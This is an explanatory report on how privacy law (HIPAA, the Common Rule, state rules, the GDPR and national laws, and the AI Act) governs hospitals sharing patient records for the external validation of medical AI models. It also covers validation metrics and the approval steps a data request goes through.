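# Privacy rules, access to hospital records and the external validation of medical AI

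## What external validation is and whose permission it needs

External validation is the testing of a finished medical AI model on patients from a hospital, region or country that supplied none of its training data. Such a model may estimate a patient's risk of dying or look for a tumour on a scan. Developers usually build it from the records of one or a few hospitals, and they normally need records from elsewhere to test whether it works there. The patients in those records came for treatment, and most have never heard of the model. Lawyers call the use of care records for something other than treating the patient "secondary use". Data protection law, ethics review and contracts between institutions govern it. The main statute in the United States is HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In the European Union it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has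 its own version of the GDPR.

### What a hospital record holds

MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gives a fair picture of a hospital record because its makers altered the original data as little as they could. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 431,000 hospital stays between 2008 and 2019. Much of it consists of codes. After a stay, trained staff read the doctors' notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases, up to 39 for one bill. The database also contains laboratory results, drug orders, vital signs and free text, mainly discharge summaries and radiology reports. Images are in a companion database, from which *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* matched 377,110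 chest images and their reports to MIMIC-IV patients.

Hospitals did not collect these records for research. Johnson and colleagues warn, for example, that a billing department has little reason to list diagnoses in order of importance. A model trained on the billing codes will learn patterns that reflect the billing office's habits as well as the patients' illnesses.

Developers want large numbers of records because predictions improve with more data. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models, Comet, on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Comet uses a patient's history to predict one event after another, simulating possible futures for that patient. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models built for a single task, and it improved as the models and the training data grew. It did worse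 than the specialised models at predicting heart disease and stroke in patients under treatment for high cholesterol, and its developers could not explain why. The records came from Cosmos, a pool to which 310 health systems contribute through the records company Epic and which only contributors may use.

Everyone else has to ask hospitals one at a time or make do with the few open databases, as most researchers in intensive care do. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that almost 80% of the studies with an external test had used some version of MIMIC, so most of them relied on records from a single Boston hospital.

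### Training, internal validation, external validation

In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the outcomes in the records. Internal validation then tests the model on held-back patients from the same source. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, points out that a good result shows only that the model is consistent within one dataset. The model may still rely on patterns specific to the hospital that supplied the records rather than on biology.

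An external test does not change the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) sets out five steps: obtain a suitable dataset, run the model on every patient in it, compare the predictions with what happened, judge whether using the model would improve decisions, and report the findings. The permissions all concern the first step. For each patient, the dataset must include at least every input the model uses and the outcome it predicts. The inputs must date from the point in care when the model would be used, so a model for use before surgery must be tested on information that staff had before surgery.

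Summary totals are therefore not enough, and neither are records from a handful of patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. For a complication that affects one patient in fifty, that means 5,000 to 10,000 records. The paper also counts a test on later patients at the same hospital as external validation. Such a test helps detect drift over time and doesn't need a second hospital's consent, but it cannot show how well the model works at other hospitals.

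### Two ways of being right

Researchers mostly report one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a hospital has two sick patients and three well ones. Pairing each sick patient with each well one gives six pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the model scores the sick patient higher. The table shows the risks that one model might assign at three imaginary hospitals.

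| | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patient | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Sick patient | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Well patient | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| Well patient | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Well patient | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Average predicted risk | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Share who are sick | 40% | 40% | 40% |

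At the second hospital the model ranks patients less accurately, so the AUC falls. At the third, every score is halved, which doesn't change the order of patients, so the ranking is as good as at the first. But the model now predicts that one patient in five is sick when two in five are. It is no longer well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't closely match the rates at which events occur.

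EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, came to overestimate that risk more and more. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone checking only the AUC would have missed the problem. Such errors matter when doctors act on a risk threshold. If a clinic offers a biopsy to every man whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates the risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

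### Why a model fails elsewhere

Patients differ between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model trained in one setting therefore starts with the wrong baseline risk in the other.

Equipment can skew a model's results more subtly. In another of their examples, a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had in large part learned which machine the hospital used for which patients, and this had raised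 its score on the ordinary internal test.

Hospitals also differ in how they record data. Across 19 hospitals, the share of ovarian tumour patients with hormone therapy on file ran from roughly zero to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and they disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. Treatment varies too, including when doctors order a test or start a drug. If a ward successfully treats the patients whom a model flags, the predicted deaths do not happen and the model's risk estimates can look too high even if they were correct. The loss of accuracy from all these differences varies by field, but *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive-care models, found that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

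### One request, step by step

Suppose a university team has trained a model that warns of kidney failure, and asks a second hospital for the records of 10,000 patients.

The hospital's privacy officer or lawyer must first determine the legal basis for using treatment records for this purpose. The lawyer fears a disclosure that a regulator later finds unlawful. The legal basis differs by country and even by project. *A guide to sharing open healthcare data* (De Kok, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed four open European databases of hospital patients, mostly from intensive care. The Amsterdam team relied on the GDPR's exemption for scientific research because it thought it unworkable to ask about 20,000 patients for consent, while the team in Bern let patients refuse.

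The next permission comes from the ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people or their records (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB). The board can waive patients' consent, as the Boston hospital's board did for MIMIC-IV, but its members will want to know what protects the patients instead. For studies of old records, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists what a board checks: how well the hospital has removed identities, how secure the data are, where they came from, and what the researchers will do if they notice a tumour that nobody had reported. Some countries don't require ethics approval for some studies. The Dutch hip-fracture study *Machine learning-based prediction of short- and long-term mortality for shared decision-making* needed neither patients' consent nor a medical ethics committee's approval.

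Privacy and security staff, who must explain any breach, ask more practical questions, such as which server will hold the files and who can log in. In the British National Health Service (NHS), a senior figure called the Caldicott guardian also oversees the confidentiality of patient information. The team behind an Oxford database of older patients, described in *Protocol for the Development and Analysis of the Oxford and Reading Cognitive*, needed the guardian's sign-off, ethics approval, a data transfer agreement, a collaboration agreement and a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data.

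The contracts office handles the data use agreement, which sets what the recipient may do with the records. Its concerns are control and money: whether the university will pass the data on, who will own any invention that comes out of them, and who will pay if they leak. Some hospitals regard the records as their own property. The data statement in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes them that way, and a Health Data Oversight Committee there decides on any release to outsiders.

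An analyst extracts the data only at this stage, by finding the right patients, pulling the relevant fields and removing anything that identifies the patients. Analysts particularly worry about missing a surname in the middle of a doctor's note. For *Use of Machine Learning for Early Detection of Maternal Cardiovascular Conditions*, an American study, the data team removed all comments and free text and gave each patient a code that only one staff member could trace back to them. Transferring the data takes less time than extracting it. Sanitas, a Spanish hospital and insurance group whose database de Kok and colleagues surveyed, sends approved researchers a download link that expires after five days.

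The order of approvals varies between institutions. *Establishing data governance for sharing and access to real-world data* (Davis, Kerkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 47-question form used at the University of Iowa. The form goes from the data brokers (staff who handle identifiable records so that researchers need not) to information security, compliance, the ethics board and the contracts office. The head of a data governance task force then decides. At least five offices look at each request, any of them can send it back with questions, and the contract was typically the slowest step. The process handled 328 requests between 2021 and mid-2024. Some researchers outside the health system doubted that they needed any of it beyond the ethics board review. Each office is accountable for a different kind of mistake, but not for a test that never takes place.

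### Four grades of identifiability

The difficulty of these steps depends largely on how easily the records identify the patients. In one invented record, Anna Berg, hospital number 4471920, born 14 March 1951, ZIP code 02115, was admitted on 3 February 2024 with pneumonia. Her creatinine (a measure of kidney function) was 2.1, and a note describes Mrs Berg as a retired teacher.

| Grade | What remains of the record | Who can trace it, and what follows |
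|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Everything | Anyone who reads it; privacy law applies in full |
| Pseudonymised | Patient P-0837, born 14 March 1951, ZIP 02115, admitted 3 February 2024, pneumonia, creatinine 2.1, retired teacher | Whoever holds the list that links P-0837 to Anna Berg; European and British data protection law still applies |
| De-identified (US term) | Patient P-0837, aged 72, ZIP 021, admitted 2024, pneumonia, creatinine 2.1, retired teacher | The hospital, if it keeps the list; HIPAA no longer covers the record |
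| Anonymous (European term) | Woman in her seventies, pneumonia, raised creatinine, in a dataset where many patients fit that description | Nobody, by any reasonable means; data protection law does not apply |

The American row follows a federal checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. Guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, lets a hospital keep a code for tracing patients if the code is not derived from information about them and the hospital does not disclose how it works. HHS describes the remaining risk of identification as "very small" but not zero. A neighbour who knew that a retired teacher of 72 had been in hospital with pneumonia might still guess which record was the teacher's. De-identified data is therefore not necessarily anonymous, and the Boston or Iowa hospital that holds the list linking codes to patients would still hold pseudonymised data in European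 terms.

Full anonymity is hard to achieve. Utrecht University's *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?* describes it as part of a continuous spectrum. The Amsterdam team deleted images and nearly all free text, replaced dates with the time since admission, and repeated the process until an outside committee accepted the remaining risk.

Every deletion may also remove information the model needs. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommends when a patient who has had polyps removed should return. It was right for 96 of 100 patients at the London NHS trust where they developed it and for 93 of 100 at a second trust in the West Midlands, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the tool had to run without its age rules at the second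 trust, which did not share dates of birth, so nobody yet knows how those rules perform outside London.

### Four answers, and what divides them

De Kok and colleagues, among others, want to make data sharing easier because they think models will serve all kinds of patients only when researchers can use large, open and varied datasets. Others want patients to keep control, and reply that developers should not receive a record made in confidence unless the patient has had a real say. A third group would send the model to the data. Hospitals could train it together by exchanging model updates instead of records (federated learning), or each could test the finished model and return only the results (federated evaluation). Some would also have each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and again at intervals, which makes records from other hospitals much less important.

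This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether a test at other hospitals reveals anything that a local test would miss, and about how much of the delay comes from privacy rules and how much from contracts, staffing and incompatible record systems. They also disagree about how likely anyone is to re-identify patients in shared data, whether the differences between people who agree to share their data and those who refuse are large enough to distort the results, and whether the reforms that governments have already tried made access faster without weakening protection.

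## What United States law requires before a hospital shares records

Suppose a company wants to test a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly damage the organs, on records of 50,000 admissions to three American hospitals, including doctors' notes. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a hospital may not use or disclose information that identifies a patient unless a provision of the rule permits it. HHS wrote the rule because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the HIPAA statute required HHS to issue privacy standards if Congress did not pass its own in time.

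HIPAA's privacy rule applies to insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle records for them. A company that only receives records for research is usually not covered, so once it has the records, its contract with the hospital matters more than HIPAA does. A Senate bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, would extend privacy duties to many such companies. The sepsis company could obtain the records by six routes, all of which allow the hospital to share them but do not require it to.

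### Asking the patients, or asking a board

A patient can authorise the release in writing. The form must describe the information, say who will disclose and receive it, state the purpose, and tell patients they can withdraw their permission. It can cover future research if it describes that research clearly enough for a patient to expect the use. The hospital generally cannot make treatment depend on signing the form.

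The company could get complete records, including exact dates, addresses, raw notes and scans, but only for patients who sign a form authorizing it. Staff would have to trace tens of thousands of people who left the hospital years ago. For patients who have died, staff would need a signature from someone who can legally act for them. HIPAA has a simpler procedure for research that concerns only the dead, but testing a sepsis model also requires survivors' records.

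An ethics board can waive the requirement for patients' authorisation, and so can a privacy board, a committee that HIPAA allows for this purpose alone. The board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy. To find this, the board needs a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and a written promise not to reuse the records or pass them on. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, or without identifiable information.

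With a waiver, a hospital can share raw notes and exact dates without patients' signatures. But a company whose model runs just as well on notes without names will struggle to show that it needs the names. The hospital must also keep track of whom it shared records with, because patients may ask for this information for six years. For a study of 50 or more people, it can answer with a list of the studies that may have included the patient's records.

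### Taking the identifiers out

HHS added a less demanding option, the limited data set, in 2002. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the department had heard many concerns that its de-identification standard would hold back research, public health work and hospital operations. To make a limited data set, the hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses, telephone numbers and record numbers. It may keep exact dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. The recipient signs a data use agreement, promising to protect the data, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and not to identify or contact anyone. HIPAA doesn't require a board to approve the release. The records are still protected health information, though, and the hospital can release them only for research, public health or health care operations.

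HIPAA does not apply to de-identified records. The more mechanical method of de-identification, called "safe harbor", requires the hospital to remove all 18 kinds of identifier on the federal checklist and to have no actual knowledge that anyone could use what remains to identify a patient. The hospital can keep only the year of any date tied to a patient, and it must put all ages above 89 into a single group. It can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover; otherwise, it must replace them with 000.

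Removing dates does limited damage to sepsis data, because an analyst can replace each timestamp with the number of hours since admission. The model can still use the fact that a patient's blood pressure fell two hours before the first antibiotic. But without the original dates, the company could no longer check whether the model gives more false alarms in the influenza season, or whether it got worse after the hospital changed its laboratory equipment in May. The company also could not compare neighbourhoods, because a three-digit ZIP area may cover half a city.

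Notes are harder to de-identify. Accountable's *HIPAA De-Identification Requirements*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, lists overlooking uncommon identifiers in free text as a common mistake. Suppose each of the 50,000 admissions has ten notes, and each note contains four identifiers. Software that finds 99% of those two million identifiers leaves 20,000 behind. The checklist does not allow even a small error rate, so a cautious hospital that uses this method will often drop the notes entirely.

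A scan can include the patient's name in the file header or on the image. The checklist also rules out full-face photographs and "comparable images", which may well include head scans from which software can rebuild the face. Chest X-rays avoid that problem, but someone still has to remove identifying details from the files.

The other method relies on an expert's judgement. Under the legal test quoted in John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, the expert must certify that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must know the accepted statistical methods and document the analysis. There is no set standard for "very small" (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). The expert defines the level for the dataset and its surroundings, and some experts put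 a time limit on their certificates because risks change.

This method is flexible because the rule refers to an "anticipated recipient", so an expert can take into account that the data will go to one company, on a locked server, under a contract that forbids re-identification. The same dataset might fail if the hospital meant to post it online. An expert may therefore accept scrubbed notes that still contain an occasional name, or dates that the hospital has shifted by a random number of days for each patient. The expert charges a fee, however, and another hospital's lawyer may not accept the certificate. Meeting the legal standard by either method does not establish how well it protects patients in practice.

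### Working for the hospital

The company can also work as the hospital's contractor, or "business associate" under HIPAA. Hospitals may use their own records for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of care, and may hire others to do this work. A hospital that wants to know whether the sepsis model works on its patients before buying it can hire the company to test it. The company then sees complete records, including raw notes, without authorisation or a waiver. It signs a business associate agreement and becomes directly answerable to HHS for protecting the data.

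Quality work counts as health care operations only if its primary aim is not to produce generalisable knowledge. A test that helps one hospital decide whether to buy a model easily meets this condition, but a test that a company designs to show publicly that its model works everywhere looks like research, even if the analyst runs the same code on the same patients. The boundary is unclear, and federal officials have said that a plan to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research.

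A contractor works for the hospital's purposes, so the company may not keep the records to improve its own product. However, if the agreement allows it, the contractor may de-identify the records and then use the result as it likes. A hospital lawyer who reads only the description of the service and skips the clause on de-identification can therefore let the company use the data for much more than a test. Contractors may also combine records from several hospitals for analyses that serve those hospitals' operations, such as a comparison of their sepsis rates.

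### The minimum necessary standard

When a hospital shares records under a waiver, as a limited data set or with a contractor, it must also make reasonable efforts to release only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. It may not release a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify this. These limits do not apply to de-identified data or where the patient has signed an authorisation. When a board has granted a waiver, the hospital may reasonably rely on the board's account of what the study needs.

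A rule that limits sharing to the minimum necessary information is hard to apply to training a model. Developers often cannot know which information is necessary until training is over, because training is largely a way to find out which details predict the outcome. The Comet models kept improving as their training data grew, which suggests that there is no natural minimum. If a privacy officer asks why a sepsis model needs a patient's dental history, the developer may only be able to say that it might help.

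External validation fits the standard much better, because a finished model has a fixed list of inputs. The company can request only those inputs, the outcome and whatever it needs to compare groups of patients. The standard may also limit the number of patients. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group requires 2,000 to 4,000 admissions per hospital, or at most 12,000 across the three. The company would have to explain why it wants 50,000. It may have a good reason, such as checking the model separately in pregnant women or in patients with cancer.

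### Payment

A hospital may not sell identifiable records unless the patients have signed an authorisation that mentions the payment. HHS interprets "sell" to include exchanges for benefits other than money. For research, the hospital may charge a reasonable fee that covers only the cost of preparing and sending the data. This fee limit also applies to limited data sets. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a lawsuit over records that the University of Chicago had shared with Google, a federal district court thought in 2020 that a free licence to use the resulting models could count as payment, though the patient lost on other grounds.

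This limit on price does not apply to de-identified records, which a hospital can sell for whatever a buyer will pay. The rules therefore give a hospital that wants income a reason to de-identify its records even when a limited data set would be more useful for research.

### The federal research rule

In addition to HIPAA, which governs patient information, a separate regulation called the Common Rule governs research on people. It is named for the common text that many federal agencies adopted. The rule applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, so a study funded by a company may not be covered. Some hospitals, however, apply it to all their research.

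Much research on records is not subject to the Common Rule's full requirements. If the researcher cannot readily work out who the patients are, the study does not count as research on human subjects. Many ethics boards put studies of de-identified records in this category, and often studies of limited data sets too. One exemption covers researchers who see identifiable records but write down their data in a form that identifies no one, provided that they do not contact or re-identify patients. Another covers analyses of health records in which HIPAA already regulates the researcher's use. A hospital's own scientist can rely on this second exemption, but a company outside HIPAA generally cannot. These exemptions apply only to the Common Rule, so an exempt study must still comply with HIPAA.

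Since January 2020, American institutions taking part in the same federally funded study have had to rely on a single ethics board, unless the study is exempt, another law requires more than one board, or the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. This requirement does not apply to the sepsis test if the company pays for it, although the three hospitals could agree to share a board. Under HIPAA, one board's waiver can cover all three.

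Each hospital may still conduct its own review. The Common Rule lets an institution's officials reject a study that an ethics board has approved, but not approve one that a board has rejected. The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, and federal guidance advises against letting researchers decide for themselves, so they usually submit a form even for an exempt study. A shared ethics board also replaces only one of the offices that must approve a request.

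### State law and the bulk data rule

HIPAA sets minimum protections, and states may add stricter ones. According to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026), New Mexico requires a patient's consent for disclosures of electronic records. To release records to outside researchers, a Minnesota hospital must tell patients in writing that it may release their records for research, and must make reasonable efforts to obtain a general authorisation. If a patient does not answer two mailed requests, the hospital may treat 60 days of silence as agreement. Some state laws also cover de-identified data. In California, a contract to sell or license de-identified patient records must forbid re-identification. If the sepsis company's three hospitals are in three states, its lawyers must check each state's rules as well as the federal ones.

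Since April 2025, hospitals must also check who owns a company seeking records and where its engineers are located. A Justice Department rule restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by companies and people with close ties to them. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, a threshold that a dataset of 50,000 admissions would almost certainly exceed. It covers data in any form, including anonymised and encrypted data, so de-identifying the records does not exempt them.

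The rule bans the sale or licensing of such data to these recipients. If an American hospital hires a vendor with a Chinese parent company, or an American developer lets an engineer in Shanghai work on the records, the arrangement must meet federal security requirements. A hospital that licenses data to a company in any other foreign country must prohibit it by contract from passing the data to the six countries. The Justice Department made exceptions for federally funded research and for some studies that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The rule requires only a few contract clauses for a company with no foreign owners or staff, but it may determine whether a company with a laboratory in Beijing can run the test at all.

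### What changed in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 HHS published the largest revision of the Privacy Rule in years. It takes effect in January 2027, and hospitals must comply by July. Most of the changes concern patients' access to their own records. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a hospital must answer a patient's request within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, adds that patients will pay nothing to view or download their records through a portal or an app. Hospitals may also disclose records without authorisation to social services and community organisations that help coordinate a person's care.

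GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December 2026 report to Congress from the federal audit office, lists HHS's aims for the revision as care coordination, patients' engagement in their care and fewer unnecessary burdens. The list does not include research, and none of the provisions that GAO, Pennic and Gayed describe changes a research route or deals with AI.

Two of the proposed changes concern care coordination, so they would not help the company test a sepsis model. NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS, summarised the first, which clarifies that health care operations include coordinating the care of individuals as well as of whole populations. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes the second, an exception to the minimum necessary standard for that work. Faster, free access for patients could matter more in the long run, because a patient who downloads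 a record may give it to anyone, including an AI developer, without the hospital's permission. That might supply a study of a few hundred volunteers with a rare disease, but it won't produce the records of 50,000 consecutive admissions.

### Choosing a route for the sepsis test

| Route | What the company could receive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Patient authorisation | Complete records and raw notes, from those who sign | Tracing tens of thousands of former patients |
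| Waiver by a board | Complete records and raw notes | Showing that records without names would not do |
| Limited data set | Exact dates, towns, ZIP codes and scrubbed notes | Cleaning the notes and agreeing a contract |
| Removal of 18 identifiers | Years, hours since admission and three-digit ZIP codes, probably no notes | Any identifier missed in the notes |
| Expert determination | What the expert accepts, often shifted dates and scrubbed notes | The expert's fee, and a standard that varies between experts |
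| Contractor for the hospital | Complete records and raw notes, for the hospital's purposes only | Keeping the work from becoming research |

The limited data set seems the best fit if the model can run on notes stripped of direct identifiers. It keeps the dates and doesn't require patients' signed authorization or, under HIPAA, a board's approval. If removing identifiers also removes something the model relies on, the company can use that to argue for a waiver of authorization. The contractor route suits a hospital that is considering buying the model, because it tells the hospital what it most needs to know, whether the model works on its own patients. But the company may get few results it can show to the next customer.

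The three hospitals could lawfully choose different methods. One might send a limited data set, another might require an expert determination and shift all the dates, and the third might remove all 18 identifiers and leave out the notes. The company could not then run the same test on all 50,000 admissions, and if the model did worse at the third hospital, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the patients or the missing notes.

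## What European and British law requires before a hospital shares records

HIPAA covers only certain organisations, but the GDPR applies to anyone who collects, stores, reads or sends information about an identifiable living person, including a software company. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a French hospital sends records to a developer for the developer's own study, each is usually the controller of its own copy. A developer that only runs a test on the hospital's instructions is a "processor" and may not use the records for anything else.

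### A lawful basis and an exception

A hospital needs two separate justifications before it shares health records. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies.

Article 6 seldom prevents a study. A public hospital or university normally relies on its public task. A company more often relies on "legitimate interests" and must then show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data, and that the patients' interests do not outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) that genuine research can carry considerable weight in that balance even if the company hopes to profit. The GDPR also presumes that research is compatible with the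 purpose for which the hospital first collected the records, so the hospital does not have to show this.

Article 9 is harder to satisfy. *GDPR Article 9*, a short summary of the provision by Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists exceptions that include explicit consent, health care, public health and research. Doctors rely on the health care exception when they open a patient's record, but a developer's study generally needs explicit consent or the research exception.

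Explicit consent requires a clear statement from patients, who must be free to refuse and to change their minds. To get consent for old records, a hospital must trace former patients, as in the United States. It can ask new patients on admission, before anyone knows which models will need testing. The EDPB accepts "broad consent" to an area of research if the hospital follows ethical standards and adds safeguards to make up for the consent being less specific. It also accepts "dynamic consent", in which patients decide about each project as it comes up.

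The research exception does not require patients' consent, but it applies only if an EU or national law provides for the research and protects the patients. Without such a law, the hospital needs explicit consent. Article 89 adds safeguards, above all that researchers use no more data than they need. They must use anonymous data if that is enough for the study, and otherwise coded data if possible. The EDPB's draft allows directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. It also suggests measures such as ethics review or a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where approved users analyse records without taking them away.

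Testing a commercial product can count as research, because the GDPR's concept of research includes privately funded work and "technological development and demonstration". The EDPB proposes six indicators of genuine research, and a developer whose project does not meet all six must justify calling it research. A test with a published protocol will probably qualify more easily than one that a sales team designed to persuade a buyer.

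Organisations must also tell patients about the new use of their records. A developer that gets records from a hospital can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR has no such exception for an organisation that collected the data directly from patients, so the hospital may have to write to thousands of people unless its earlier notices already covered the study.

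### One study, several national laws

The GDPR is a single regulation, but the EDPB acknowledges that it leaves "ample room" for national law on research. Countries can write their own research exceptions and add conditions for health data. *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes research institutions and trial sponsors struggling with the resulting differences between countries. The EDPB's draft guidelines do not cover these national laws, so they will not remove the differences.

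| Country | When a hospital may use records for research without consent |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | The research serves the public interest, and asking patients is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |
| Ireland | A national committee finds that the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the interest in asking; some low-risk reviews by the hospital's own staff are exempt |
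| Germany | The hospital studies its own records under the Health Data Use Act of 2024, which generally does not let it pass them to outsiders |
| France | The study follows a standard procedure of the CNIL, the data protection regulator, or the CNIL authorises it |

The Dutch rule allowed the Amsterdam intensive care team to release its database without patients' consent. An Irish hospital with the same records would probably have needed the committee's approval, and a German one would have needed a different legal ground for sharing them. A developer testing one model in all four countries may therefore have to rely on consent in one and a research law in another, even if it asks every hospital for the same fields.

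### When coded data are personal data

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on whether data with codes in place of names are still personal data. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

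The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the lower court that coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, according to its press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). They may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court set the earlier judgment aside and sent the case back.

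The Court was applying a regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. So if a hospital replaces names with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the file to a developer, the hospital still holds personal data. It needs both justifications for sending the file, and it must tell patients who will receive it.

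The developer may be outside the GDPR if it has no realistic way to identify anyone. That depends on what the file contains as well as who has the list. If one row describes a 94-year-old woman with a rare disease, admitted on the day of a train crash, a newspaper search might identify her. The developer would then be handling personal data even if it never saw the list. The same could happen if it passed the file to a company that held other information about the patients.

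The ruling therefore helps developers more than it helps hospitals, although hospitals decide whether to share. Hospitals also still lack a settled test for anonymity. In April 2026, the EDPB (2026) announced a team to speed up work on its unfinished anonymisation guidelines. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments were still under negotiation last summer.

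### When the model itself contains personal data

A developer that sends its model to the hospital may not avoid these problems, because the model may contain personal data about the patients whose records trained it. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested, the EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model's internal numbers can retain information about individuals even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

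A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in its training set is "insignificant", and the chance of obtaining such data by querying the model, even by accident, is too. Regulators should consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the time and money each would take. They may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

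A score that adds up twelve measurements and was fitted to 50,000 patients should easily count as anonymous. A language model trained on discharge letters needs much closer examination, because it might repeat part of a letter. If such a model is not anonymous, sending it to another hospital shares data about the original patients, and the developer needs a legal justification for that too.

Under the opinion, a hospital that receives a model containing personal data should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should be more thorough when the hospital's use of the model poses greater risks. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not make later use of it unlawful. Developers therefore have good reason to document their attempts to extract records from their own models.

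### Sending records outside the EU

A hospital needs no extra permission to send personal data to another EU country, but it does to send the data elsewhere. Letting someone outside the EU view records on a European server also counts as a transfer. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises another country's protection as essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed its decision for the United Kingdom in December 2025.

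The Commission's decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Many non-profit hospitals and public universities cannot join, because the framework is open only to organisations under certain federal regulators. These institutions usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses instead, and the European hospital must assess whether American law would undermine the commitments in those clauses. *EDPS v SRB* did not concern a transfer abroad, so a cautious hospital will apply these rules to coded records as well.

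### The AI Act's demand for representative data

The EU's AI Act regulates products according to risk. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Article 10 requires developers to train and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the developer intends the product to work.

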